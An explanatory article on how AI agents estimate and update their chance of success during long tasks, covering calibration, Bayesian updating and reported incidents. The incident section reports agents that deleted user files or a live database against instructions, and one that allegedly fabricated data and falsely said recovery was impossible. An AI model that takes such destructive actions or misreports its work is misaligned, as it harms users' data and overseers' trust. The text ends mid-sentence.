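# Tracking confidence and noticing errors partway through long AI agent tasks

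## Agents, long tasks and running estimates of success

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task with the help of other programs. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. The model writes a request, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and writes the next request, until it gives a final answer or runs out of time or budget. People use agents to repair software, search databases and run experiments, and a long job can take hundreds of rounds. Some rounds go wrong well before the end. Users want to know during the task how likely it is to succeed. That estimate depends on whether the agent treats a bad result as a problem and how much the estimate changes in response.

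A *tool call* is a request the agent makes to a program, such as a shell command, a search or a database query. An *observation* is what the agent reads back. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, with every action, observation and piece of reasoning in order. In a short invented example, the agent's task is to fix a billing program that prints due dates one day early.

1. The agent searches the project for the words "due date". The observation is a file name, billing.py.
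2. It opens the file. The observation is the code, with a faulty subtraction on line 41.
3. It runs a command to replace line 41. The observation is an error message: the command found no matching text and changed nothing.
4. It runs the project's tests, small programs that check the main one. The observation is "12 passed".
5. It adds a line about the repair to the project's change log. The observation is "saved".
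6. It reports that it has fixed the bug.

The bug is still there. The tests passed because none of the twelve checks a due date, and the only evidence that the repair had failed was the observation at step 3. This failure came with an error message, but tools can also return a wrong result that looks normal, which gives the agent less evidence that something failed.

### How long the tasks are

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them, then runs the agent six times on each task. It fits a curve of the agent's success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

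In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The Faster, Please! newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gave the result as roughly 16 hours of skilled human work. METR warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To place a model, the test needs both tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails, and it was running out of tasks that the strongest models fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had already pointed to the size of the problem with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

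The horizon measures how hard a task is, and METR rejects the common reading of it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person 16 hours may take an agent much less time.

In November 2026, METR published a newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to the news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on The Information for the figure. Faisal adds that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the figure warrants at least as much caution as the one from May.

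Agents succeed less often at ordinary work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents working alone on the company's own research tasks succeeded at 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied greatly by kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. Anyone who knows the kind of job can therefore make a fair guess at the chance of success before the agent starts, and an estimate made during the work is useful only if it improves on that guess.

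### Why an early mistake costs more

If each step of a task has a 99% chance of going right, the steps are independent, and nobody repairs mistakes, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a 200-step task about 13% of the time. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* similarly reported that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single actions.

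The position of the mistake matters too. If step 10 goes wrong and 200 steps follow, all 200 may build on the error, as later steps built on the false change log entry in the billing example, and the agent spends time and money on them. A warning at step 11 could save nearly all of that work, whereas a warning at step 205 saves five steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), stresses that mistakes also become harder to locate as the trajectory gets longer.

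The 13% figure leaves out the agent's chance to notice and repair the mistake at each of the two hundred remaining steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, attributed much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A failed command at step 10 is therefore evidence against success, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the agent does next.

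### Running confidence

*Running confidence* is the estimated probability, at a given step, that the current attempt will succeed in the end. If *h* stands for everything in the trajectory up to step *t*, running confidence at step *t* is

P(the attempt succeeds | *h*).

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) use a broader version of this quantity in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They ask for the probability that an agent will succeed given the information available at the time, which may be the task description alone, a partial trajectory or a finished piece of work. The estimate can come from the working agent or from a second copy of the model that reads the trajectory.

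Whether a single step is correct is separate from whether the attempt will succeed. In the billing example, running the tests at step 4 was a good step even though the attempt was about to fail. If the agent had responded to the error at step 3 by rereading line 41 and retrying with the right text, the attempt would have succeeded despite the failed step.

Accurate estimates for every step do not guarantee an accurate estimate for the whole task, as Lin and colleagues show with a counterexample. In a simpler one, a task has two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, and the agent correctly rates each step at 90%. The whole task succeeds 90% of the time if the steps always fail together, 81% if they are independent, and 80% if they never fail together. For 200 steps at 99% each, the same reasoning allows anything from 0% to 99%. Real steps are far from independent, because each one starts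 from what the agent wrote earlier.

Running confidence also has to cover what the agent has yet to do, including its chance of catching its own mistakes, whereas the reviewer of a finished repair judges something that is already right or wrong. The reviewer has more to look at, but by then the only choices are to accept the work, reject it or start again.

### Ways of obtaining an estimate

The simplest way to estimate an agent's chance of success is to prompt the model for a probability from 0 to 100, either at fixed points in the task or after every step. This works with any model and takes little extra compute. It is unclear whether the number is informative. Across four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

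A second source is the model's own token probabilities. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Low probabilities on the tokens it picked suggest uncertainty. Some providers don't give access to these probabilities, and a low value can reflect doubt about wording rather than substance, since the model may be choosing between two phrasings of the same answer. Token probabilities are even less reliable as a guide to what the tools have done. If a database returns stale figures, the model can copy them with high probability on every token. Researchers also read a model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, but these miss the same errors when nothing in the text reveals them.

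Comparing repeated attempts takes more computing but less access to the model. This method runs the agent several times on the same task and counts how often the results agree. Four matching answers out of five suggest more confidence than two out of five. In METR's repeated runs on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The method can mislead on the tasks the agent always fails, because if it makes the same mistake in every run, its results agree perfectly. Repetition is also awkward partway through a task, because each attempt has to restart from a saved copy of the situation, and restoring that copy doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

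The remaining way is to train a separate scorer. Developers collect finished trajectories, label each as a success or a failure, and fit a model that predicts the label from a full or partial trajectory. Lin and colleagues point to one such method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which computes its confidence from features of the whole run. A scorer can learn warning signs that are missing from the agent's stated confidence. But it needs many labelled attempts, and it may be inaccurate on tasks unlike those in its training data.

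### Calibration and ranking

Estimates of success can be good in two ways, and one does not guarantee the other. They can be *calibrated*, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of attempts rated at 70% succeed. They can also rank attempts well, giving higher estimates to those that succeed than to those that fail.

*Overconfidence* is the amount by which the average stated probability of success exceeds the *base rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. Kaddour and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex review finished code changes for 100 software tasks. Its average estimate was 73% and the base rate was 35%, so it was overconfident by 38 percentage points.

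*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, looks more closely. One sorts the attempts into bins by stated probability (80 to 89%, 90 to 100% and so on), takes the gap in each bin between the average estimate and the share that succeeded, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of attempts:

ECE = Σ (attempts in bin / all attempts) × |average estimate in bin − success rate in bin|.

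The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

The table below lists ten invented attempts, with estimates from two invented agents, A and B. Five attempts succeeded, so the base rate is 50%.

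| Attempt | Outcome | A's estimate | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 99% | 60% |
| 2 | failure | 92% | 60% |
| 3 | success | 94% | 40% |
| 4 | failure | 88% | 40% |
| 5 | success | 97% | 60% |
| 6 | failure | 95% | 40% |
| 7 | success | 98% | 40% |
| 8 | failure | 90% | 60% |
| 9 | success | 96% | 60% |
| 10 | failure | 91% | 40% |

A's average estimate is 94% and its success rate is 50%, so it is overconfident by 44 points. Its estimates fall into two ECE bins. One holds a single failed attempt rated 88%, a gap of 88 points. The other holds nine attempts with an average estimate of 94.7% and a success rate of 55.6%, a gap of 39.1 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of attempts, is 44 points, so the ECE is 0.44. The ECE equals the overconfidence here because A's estimates are too high in both bins. If some bins were too high and others too low, the errors would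 cancel in the overconfidence figure but not in the ECE. A's estimates still rank successes above failures almost perfectly. Of the 25 possible pairs of a success and a failure, only one is in the wrong order (attempts 3 and 6), so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96.

B rated five attempts at 60%, of which three succeeded, and five at 40%, of which two succeeded, so it has no calibration error. But two of its five successes got the lower rating, and its AUROC is 0.60.

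Suppose a supervisor stops every attempt with an estimate below 50%. With A's estimates, this rule stops no attempts. With B's, it stops three that would have failed and two that would have succeeded. A supervisor who had seen A's past record could raise the threshold to 93%, which would stop four of the five failures and no successes. A record of past outcomes can correct the scale of A's estimates, but rescaling would not help B, because its estimates contain little information about which attempts will succeed.

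Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to the estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews. This method fits an S-shaped curve from stated estimates to actual outcomes, and it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01. The curve only rises, so it cannot change the order of the attempts, and the AUROC stayed at 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.70 that includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. A near-zero calibration error after rescaling is therefore weak evidence that the estimates can pick out the attempts that will fail.

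Measuring calibration is more complicated on long tasks because one attempt produces many estimates. For example, if 100 attempts are rated at 60% at step 5 and 80 succeed, while another 100 are rated at 60% at step 40 and 40 succeed, the pooled success rate is exactly 60%. The ECE is then zero, although the early estimates are 20 points too low and the late ones 20 points too high. Lin and colleagues propose computing the error separately at checkpoints along the trajectory. In their own agent runs, pooling the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

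## Files lost after a failed command: how one unnoticed mistake spreads

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, tried Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs in the command line. He asked it to reorganise a folder, and by the end of the session only one of the files remained. As in the invented billing example, a command failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked.

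Nearly everything known about the session comes from Gupta, who described it in a post on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and links to a "purported record" of the conversation. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* says the post has since been deleted. The fullest retelling is WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), which draws on Gupta's technical analysis. The accounts agree on the main steps, but they all rely on Gupta's interpretation of his own session.

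### From one failed command to one remaining file

Gupta wanted to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one, called "anuraag_xyz project" according to LatestLY. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It sensibly proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files into it.

The agent ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder. The command failed without creating the folder, but the agent went on to move the files.

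If the destination of a Windows move command is an existing folder, the file goes into it. If nothing exists there, the command gives the file the destination's name. The first file therefore took the name meant for the folder. The second file took the same name and overwrote the first, the third overwrote the second, and so on until only the last file remained.

The agent could have caught the mistake at several points:

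| Point in the session | State of the files | Available check and what it would have shown | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mkdir | All intact | Listing the parent folder: no new folder | Started moving files |
| After the first move | All intact, one with a new name | Listing the destination: a single file where the folder should be | Moved the next file |
| During the later moves | One more file lost with each command | Counting the files: the total falls by one each time | Kept moving files |
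| After the last move | One file left | Opening the new folder: it does not exist | Gave Gupta a location where the files were not |
| When Gupta asked it to undo the moves | One file left | The failed undo commands: nothing to move back | Admitted that it had lost the data |

Gupta calls the missing step a "read-after-write" check. After a command that should change something, the agent reads back the result before relying on it. A check after mkdir would have taken a single command. A check after the first move would still have prevented any loss, because the second move was the first to overwrite a file. Later checks could only have limited the loss.

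The agent admitted its mistake after the undo commands had failed. ITPro quotes it as writing that the mkdir command "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful. It also guessed, without checking, that the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location", but according to Gupta's analysis the files had overwritten one another.

A *loud failure* is a tool failure that comes with an explicit error message, and a *quiet failure* is a tool result that looks normal but is wrong or incomplete. The word "likely" leaves open which kind the mkdir failure was. If mkdir returned an error message, the agent disregarded it. If mkdir returned nothing unusual, the agent could have learned of the failure only by looking for the folder. The move commands were quiet failures. Windows renames a file when the destination is missing, so each command worked as designed but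 did something the agent had not intended.

### Other agents that deleted the wrong thing

The same month, an agent from Replit, which sells AI coding tools, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The user, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to alter code without his permission. According to ITPro, the database held more than 1,200 records of executives and data on around 1,200 companies. Lemkin also accused the agent of "creating fake data, fake reports" to cover up bugs before the deletion.

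The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. Gemini CLI had given a location for files that no longer existed, while Replit's agent had said data was lost when it still existed. In both cases the user found out by checking. When asked how serious its mistake was, Replit's agent answered 95 out of 100, but a rating given after the damage was of little use as a warning.

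Two incidents from 2026 show that newer agents can still act on mistaken assumptions about the files they are working with. In the first, Fortune (2026) reported that a small setup mistake on a new laptop caused an automated clean-up to misidentify which parts of a system were safe to delete. It erased the live production system instead of duplicates. The owner, Grigorev, recovered his data with help from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. He wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that letting it both plan and execute the changes had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

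The second incident is described in more detail, but the source is weaker, a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reported in September 2026 that a developer had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. He told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the computer, in this case the developer's working files. When the agent cleaned out the test copy, it followed the junctions and deleted those files.

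The clean-up deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. Only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were working files. Before deleting anything, the agent could have checked whether any folder was a junction, or counted the files on its deletion list, which held more than seven times the intended number. The deletion also destroyed the copies stored in Git, a program that keeps old versions of files, so Git could still list thousands of file names but not restore their contents.

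Claude Code reported the damage plainly, telling the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. This was a better report than the false location Gupta was given, but it came too late to save the files. An agent that deletes hundreds of files a second can do all its damage between two observations, so it has to check before it runs the command.

Cases like these make the news because data was lost. An agent's recovery from the same mkdir failure, by listing the folder and trying again, would go unreported. The incidents therefore help explain how a mistake spreads, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

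### Locating the first decisive error

*Failure attribution* is the task of finding the step in a failed trajectory that caused the failure. One common way to define that step uses a thought experiment. Take the recorded trajectory, replace the action at one step with a correct one, and let the agent continue from there. The first decisive error is the earliest step at which such a replacement turns the failure into a success:

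t* = min { t : correcting the action at step t leads to success }.

In Gupta's session, the mkdir command fits the definition. If the folder had existed, the same move commands would have done what he asked. Correcting the first or second move would also have saved the files, so the definition has to specify the earliest step.

The last step at which a correction still works matters just as much to someone supervising an agent. For Gupta that was the second move, two commands after mkdir. In the billing example the decisive error came at step 3, but the agent could have repaired the code at any time until it sent its final report. The number of steps between the decisive error and the last chance to correct it depends mostly on whether the agent's actions can be undone. A warning that arrived five steps late would still let the agent fix the billing code, but it would be too late to save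 Gupta's files.

The definition can be hard to apply. Suppose mkdir failed because the agent lacked permission to create folders there. Correcting that command might then be impossible, and the decisive error would be the first file move, which the agent made without checking that the folder existed. The choice of decisive error affects whether the suggested repair is a better mkdir command or a habit of checking that the folder exists before moving files.

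Results also vary between runs of the same agent, so correcting a step usually raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it. An investigator can instead look for the step where the chance of success falls most, but estimating that chance takes many reruns from each step. Someone reading a single log can only judge which step looks responsible for the failure.

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) cites *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn from Failures* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) as showing that errors can also spread across an agent's planning, memory and actions, and the surrounding system. Similarly, in Gupta's session, a failed action left the agent with a false belief about the folder, and the agent planned the moves, and later the undo commands, based on that belief.

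### Failures that start outside the agent

Singh and colleagues study errors that a reader of the trajectory may be unable to find because nothing in it looks wrong. They audited tools in ToolUniverse, a platform that gives AI agents access to scientific databases and programs. An agent's request passes through several layers. The agent calls a *wrapper*, a small program that presents a database as a tool. The wrapper sends the request to the database's *API*, the interface through which other programs get data from it. Information can go missing at each layer as the response comes back.

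They define a silent failure as an interaction that meets three conditions:

1. The tool call appears successful.
2. The returned information is incomplete, transformed, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task.
3. Nothing adequately discloses this limitation to the agent or user downstream.

One example is an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". The third condition makes "silent failure" narrower than "quiet failure", because a truncated result no longer counts once somebody has pointed out the truncation. Under this condition, the agent can also cause a silent failure by misreading good data.

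In the audit, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first compared the documentation, web pages and known faults of each database and proposed places where information might get lost. An agent running on a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, then answered test questions aimed at each suspected fault. The questions did not ask the agent to look for missing data, so the tests showed how it behaved without a warning. If the first question exposed a failure, the agent answered four more about the same fault.

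Two of the authors then checked the results for 15 databases by repeating the calls themselves. They confirmed 91 of 198 test cases as failures, or 46%. Because every test case targeted a suspected fault, the 46% is better read as how often the model's suspicions were confirmed, rather than how often tool calls fail silently. The authors also say that their proportions are not representative, and the paper describes the 15 databases as a random selection in one place and as a selection based on documented candidate failures in another. More than half of the faults the model proposed were not confirmed, which is a reason to have people check a model's diagnoses of failures.

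Most of the 91 confirmed failures arose before the data reached the agent, with 52 in the API layer and 25 in the wrapper layer, together 85%. Three could not be traced to a source. The others came from limits of the underlying databases or from the agent's interpretation, which caused some of the failures for six of the 15 databases. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences, followed by problems with search, filtering or ranking, with 20.

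Some of the cases show how ordinary these faults are:

- A search of EMDB, a database of electron microscopy structures, returns at most 1,000 entries out of more than 61,000. An agent that treats the result of a broad search as complete may have seen less than 2% of the collection.
- The API of BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, supplies quality scores for each genome. The wrapper drops them, so the agent can't tell a good genome record from a poor one.
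- ChIP-Atlas, a database on how proteins bind to DNA, gives each result a score equal to −10 × log₁₀(q), where q is a measure of statistical significance and smaller values mean stronger evidence. The agent read a score of 500 as a raw count, when it stands for a q of 10⁻⁵⁰.
- Asked to find clinical trials with "FDAAA 801 Violations", the agent searched ClinicalTrials.gov for the entire phrase instead of "FDAAA 801" and got an empty response.

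The last two are the agent's own errors, and it had a fair chance of catching them by reading the documentation or trying a shorter search. It had almost no chance in the BV-BRC case, because a field that the wrapper has removed leaves no trace in the observation, and repeating the call gives the same answer. Gupta's agent could have found its mistake just by listing a folder, but the auditors had to compare the tool's output with the raw API and the public website to find the missing field.

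As with the move commands in Gupta's session, the agent then takes a partial result as complete and builds a stronger claim on it, which Singh and colleagues call silent amplification. They also observed that the agent generally disclosed obvious failures, such as a refused login or an unavailable API, but often failed to mention that a result might have been cut short. This observation comes from tests of one lightweight model with a single tool, and the paper gives no rates.

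One remedy they propose is for tools and wrappers to report their own limits in machine-readable form, so that the agent can take those limits into account. For example, if an EMDB search returned its 1,000 entries with a note that 61,000 exist, the agent would have a reason to narrow the search or tell the user that the list is partial.

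## How confidence should change after a failed tool call: a worked example

The failed mkdir command should have lowered the estimated chance that Gupta's agent would finish its task, by an amount that depends on how often agents succeed after similar failures. In an invented record of 1,000 past attempts at one kind of programming task, 700 succeeded, so a new attempt starts with a running confidence of 70%. In some of the past attempts a web request timed out, and in all of them the agent tested the program's core function.

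| Observation | Among the 700 successes | Among the 300 failures | Success rate after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web request times out | 70 (10%) | 45 (15%) | 70/115 = 61% |
| The core test fails | 35 (5%) | 90 (30%) | 35/125 = 28% |
| The core test passes | 665 (95%) | 210 (70%) | 665/875 = 76% |

The timeout and the failed test are both easy to notice, but they should lower the agent's confidence by very different amounts. Servers time out almost as often in successful attempts as in failed ones, so a timeout should lower confidence by only 9 points. A failed core test is six times as common in attempts that go on to fail as in those that succeed, so it should lower confidence by 42 points.

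### The updating rule

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Let S stand for the success of the attempt, F for its failure and *o* for the new observation. Then

P(S | *o*) = P(*o* | S) × P(S) / P(*o*)

P(F | *o*) = P(*o* | F) × P(F) / P(*o*).

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(*o*) and leaves

P(S | *o*) / P(F | *o*) = [P(S) / P(F)] × [P(*o* | S) / P(*o* | F)].

The new odds of success equal the old odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the observation occurs in attempts that succeed divided by how often it occurs in attempts that fail. A confidence of 70% means odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The timeout has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, so the odds fall to 1.56 and the probability to 1.56/2.56, or 61%. The failed test has a ratio of 0.05/0.30, or one sixth, so from the same starting odds of 2.33, the odds fall to 0.39 and the probability to 28%.

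The odds form makes it easy to apply the same evidence to a different starting point. An agent at 90% has odds of 9, and a failed core test with the same likelihood ratio cuts them to 1.5, a probability of 60%, which is still better than even.

An agent without a record of past attempts has to guess both percentages. If it considers only how often bad attempts time out, it will overreact to a timeout, since good attempts time out too.

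The agent can combine several observations by multiplying their ratios, provided that each ratio takes the earlier observations into account. Suppose the agent reruns the failed core test without changing the code, and it fails again. If the test always gives the same result on the same code, the second failure was certain whether the attempt was good or bad, so its ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 28%. Multiplying by one sixth again would wrongly lower confidence to 6%.

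### Results that look normal

The same rule covers quiet failures. A normal-looking result raises confidence only if it would probably have looked different had something gone wrong.

Suppose an agent is 70% confident that its import of a customer list into a database will succeed, and the import command prints "done" in 99% of the attempts that succeed and 97% of those that fail. The ratio of those rates is 1.02, so seeing "done" should raise its confidence only to about 70.4%. The agent then checks whether the number of rows in the database matches the original list. If the counts match in 98% of successful attempts and 60% of failed ones, a match raises its confidence to about 80%, and a mismatch lowers it to about 11%. The row count gives the agent much stronger evidence than the "done" message did.

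In Gupta's session, a listing of the parent folder would have served the same purpose as the row count.

A check is useless if it has the same fault it is supposed to find. The wrapper for the genome database that Singh and colleagues audited drops the quality scores on every call, so repeating the call has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the agent's confidence.

### Why confidence should not drift predictably

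Before the core test runs, the agent can already work out where its confidence might go. The test fails in 125 of 1,000 attempts, so there is a 12.5% chance that confidence will drop to 28% and an 87.5% chance that it will rise to 76%. The average is

0.125 × 28% + 0.875 × 76% = 3.5% + 66.5% = 70%,

which is the present confidence. This holds for any observation. Let *o* range over all the possible results of the next step, exactly one of which will occur. The expected future confidence is

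Σ P(*o*) × P(S | *o*) = Σ P(S and *o*) = P(S).

The first equality is the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because every successful attempt produces exactly one of the results. Repeating the argument extends it to any number of steps ahead. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

An agent therefore shouldn't expect a check to raise its confidence on average. If it expects the tests to make it more confident on average, it already has reason to be more confident and should raise its estimate now.

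The rule applies to averages, so single attempts can look quite different. In the example, confidence usually rises by 6 points and occasionally drops by 42. A sound estimate may therefore rise gradually through a long, uneventful attempt, and a rising curve from one attempt does not indicate a fault.

Averages over many attempts are more informative. Suppose agents report an average confidence of 70% at step 10 and 85% at step 50 of the same attempts. Those attempts have only one success rate, so a supervisor knows that at least one average is wrong before learning how any attempt ended. The supervisor needs the outcomes to tell whether the early estimates were too low or the late ones too high.

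The comparison has to include attempts that finished before step 50, using their last estimates. If successful attempts tend to finish early, the ones still running will have a lower average even when every estimate is sound. A lack of drift also proves little by itself, because an agent that reports 70% at every step of every attempt never drifts, even though it ignores all new evidence.

### Tests of the property on language models

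Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models change their estimates without new evidence. They gave models including GPT-4 data from simple random processes such as coin flips, had the models generate more data, and checked whether reading this generated data changed the models' predictions on average. Under the martingale property, it should not, because the generated data contain no new evidence. Predictions mostly stayed stable over short sequences but drifted over longer ones.

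*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered the same question repeatedly while reading its earlier answers. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers sampled separately removed most of the early drift, and so did additional training that penalised it. The paper notes that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Since one experiment found the drift late and the other early, neither helps much to predict where it would appear in an agent's work.

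A model's reasoning can also pull its estimates further towards its starting view. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models, among them GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. A separate model rated the belief expressed at each stage of the reasoning. The researchers then fitted the line

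change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀.

If the martingale property holds, the slope β₁ is zero. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so beliefs that started high tended to rise more than those that started low. The slope averaged 0.103 on contested opinions. At that slope, a model that starts at 80% moves about 5 points further upward in one reasoning step than one that starts at 30%. Forecasts were less accurate where the slope was further from zero. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely changed the average slope (0.072, compared with 0.075 with no prompt).

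A model that adds 5 points at every step, whatever its starting belief, has a slope of zero, so its drift appears only in β₀. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found something similar in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. They ran 60 three-round debates among ten models and privately asked each side for its chance of winning. One side wins each debate, so sound estimates must average 50%, but the actual average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. When identical copies debated each other and the prompt put their odds at exactly 50%, the average began at the correct 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%, so the later estimates were clearly the wrong ones.

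These experiments show that a model can become more confident just by producing more text, which matters for an agent that writes reasoning between tool calls. But none of them gave the models tools, so they don't measure how an agent reacts to a failed command or test. The next section covers curves measured from working coding agents, which are more direct evidence.

### Compounding errors and repairs

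By the first section's calculation, which leaves out repairs, a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step gives a 100-step attempt a 37% chance of success. Now suppose that the agent catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten. Only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage, and the chance of success is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%. In general, with *n* steps, an error rate *e* and a repaired share *r*,

chance of success = (1 − *e* × (1 − *r*))ⁿ.

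Repairing half of the mistakes gives 61%, the same as making half as many in the first place.

The formula overestimates the agent's chance of success because it assumes that every mistake is equally repairable and that repairs take no steps and cause no new mistakes. Gupta's second move command destroyed a file, and *r* is zero at a step like that, however careful the agent is afterwards.

The repaired share is a property of the agent, so running confidence has to depend on how the agent behaves. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has terms for this. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action given everything so far, and the *value* of a policy is the reward it can expect from that point on. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the value is the probability of success:

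V(*h*) = P(the attempt succeeds | *h*, and the agent continues with its policy).

Running confidence is this value, repairs included, and it is what a trained scorer tries to estimate.

How far confidence should fall after a failed test depends on how the agent responds to the failure. In the invented record, the core test failed in 125 attempts, and 35 of those attempts still succeeded. Imagine a second agent that rereads its code after a failed test and rescues half of the other 90. It succeeds in 80 of the 125, so its confidence after a failed test should be 64% instead of 28%. Its starting confidence should also be higher, at 74.5%, because 745 of its 1,000 attempts succeed. For the second agent, the failed test is roughly as weak a warning as the timeout was for the first. A likelihood ratio measured on one agent can therefore mislead a supervisor who applies it to another agent, or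 to the same agent after an update that changes how it handles errors.

### From calibrated steps to a calibrated attempt

It is tempting to get the chance of success by multiplying the agent's confidence in each step. The first section's example of two steps, each with a 90% success rate, showed why the product can be wrong. Lin and colleagues give the exact relation for two steps with success rates *p₁* and *p₂*:

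P(both succeed) = *p₁p₂* + ρ × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)) × √(*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With two 90% steps and a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 85.5%, compared with 81% for independent steps. Perfectly calibrated confidence in each step carries no information about ρ.

For longer attempts, the correct calculation multiplies together the chances that each step goes right, given that all the earlier ones did. The result equals the chance of success only if mistakes can't be repaired, an assumption Lin and colleagues call *absorbing failure*. They note that agents that retry or change plan don't satisfy it.

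They also found two opposite errors in the simple product. Overconfidence about each step makes it too high, while steps that tend to succeed or fail together make it too low. On short chains of questions, overconfidence dominated and the product overstated the chance of success. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the dependence between steps was stronger. For both models tested, multiplying the true success rates of the steps understated the chance of an error-free run beyond the first few steps. Since the size of each error varies with the task, no fixed correction to the product will work everywhere.

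Lin and colleagues instead recommend asking for the chance that the whole attempt will succeed and comparing the answers with outcomes separately at each checkpoint.

In their main experiment, the pooled calibration error hid underconfidence at the first step and overconfidence at the last. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The agent could search or answer, had at most six steps, and estimated its chance of success at each one. Across all 954 checkpoints, the calibration error was 0.125. At step 1, the average estimate was about 49% and the success rate about 66%, so the estimate was 16.6 points too low. At step 6, the average estimate was about 45% and the success rate about 13%, so it was 32 points too high.

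Only 15 attempts reached step 6, and they were far from typical. Most attempts finished in three steps, and 77% of those succeeded. An attempt still searching at step 6 had probably run into trouble, so reaching that step was itself a reason for the agent to lower its estimate. Its average estimate at step 6 was only about 4 points lower than its average at step 1 across all questions.

Rescaling the estimates did not fix this. The researchers fitted one rising curve from stated estimates to outcomes across all checkpoints, which cut the pooled calibration error to 0.028. This shrank the early gaps but left the late ones almost unchanged, because a single curve adjusts a 45% estimate the same way at step 1 and step 6. A correction that also uses the step number could adjust them differently, but fitting it would require data from many long attempts.

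The authors caution that most attempts were very short and that an older open model is poor evidence about the strongest current agents. When they repeated the test with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, its stated estimates had significantly larger errors than a baseline that used only the step number.

### SAUP and UProp

Some methods derive a score for the whole attempt from uncertainty signals at each step. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the steps with a weighted root mean square:

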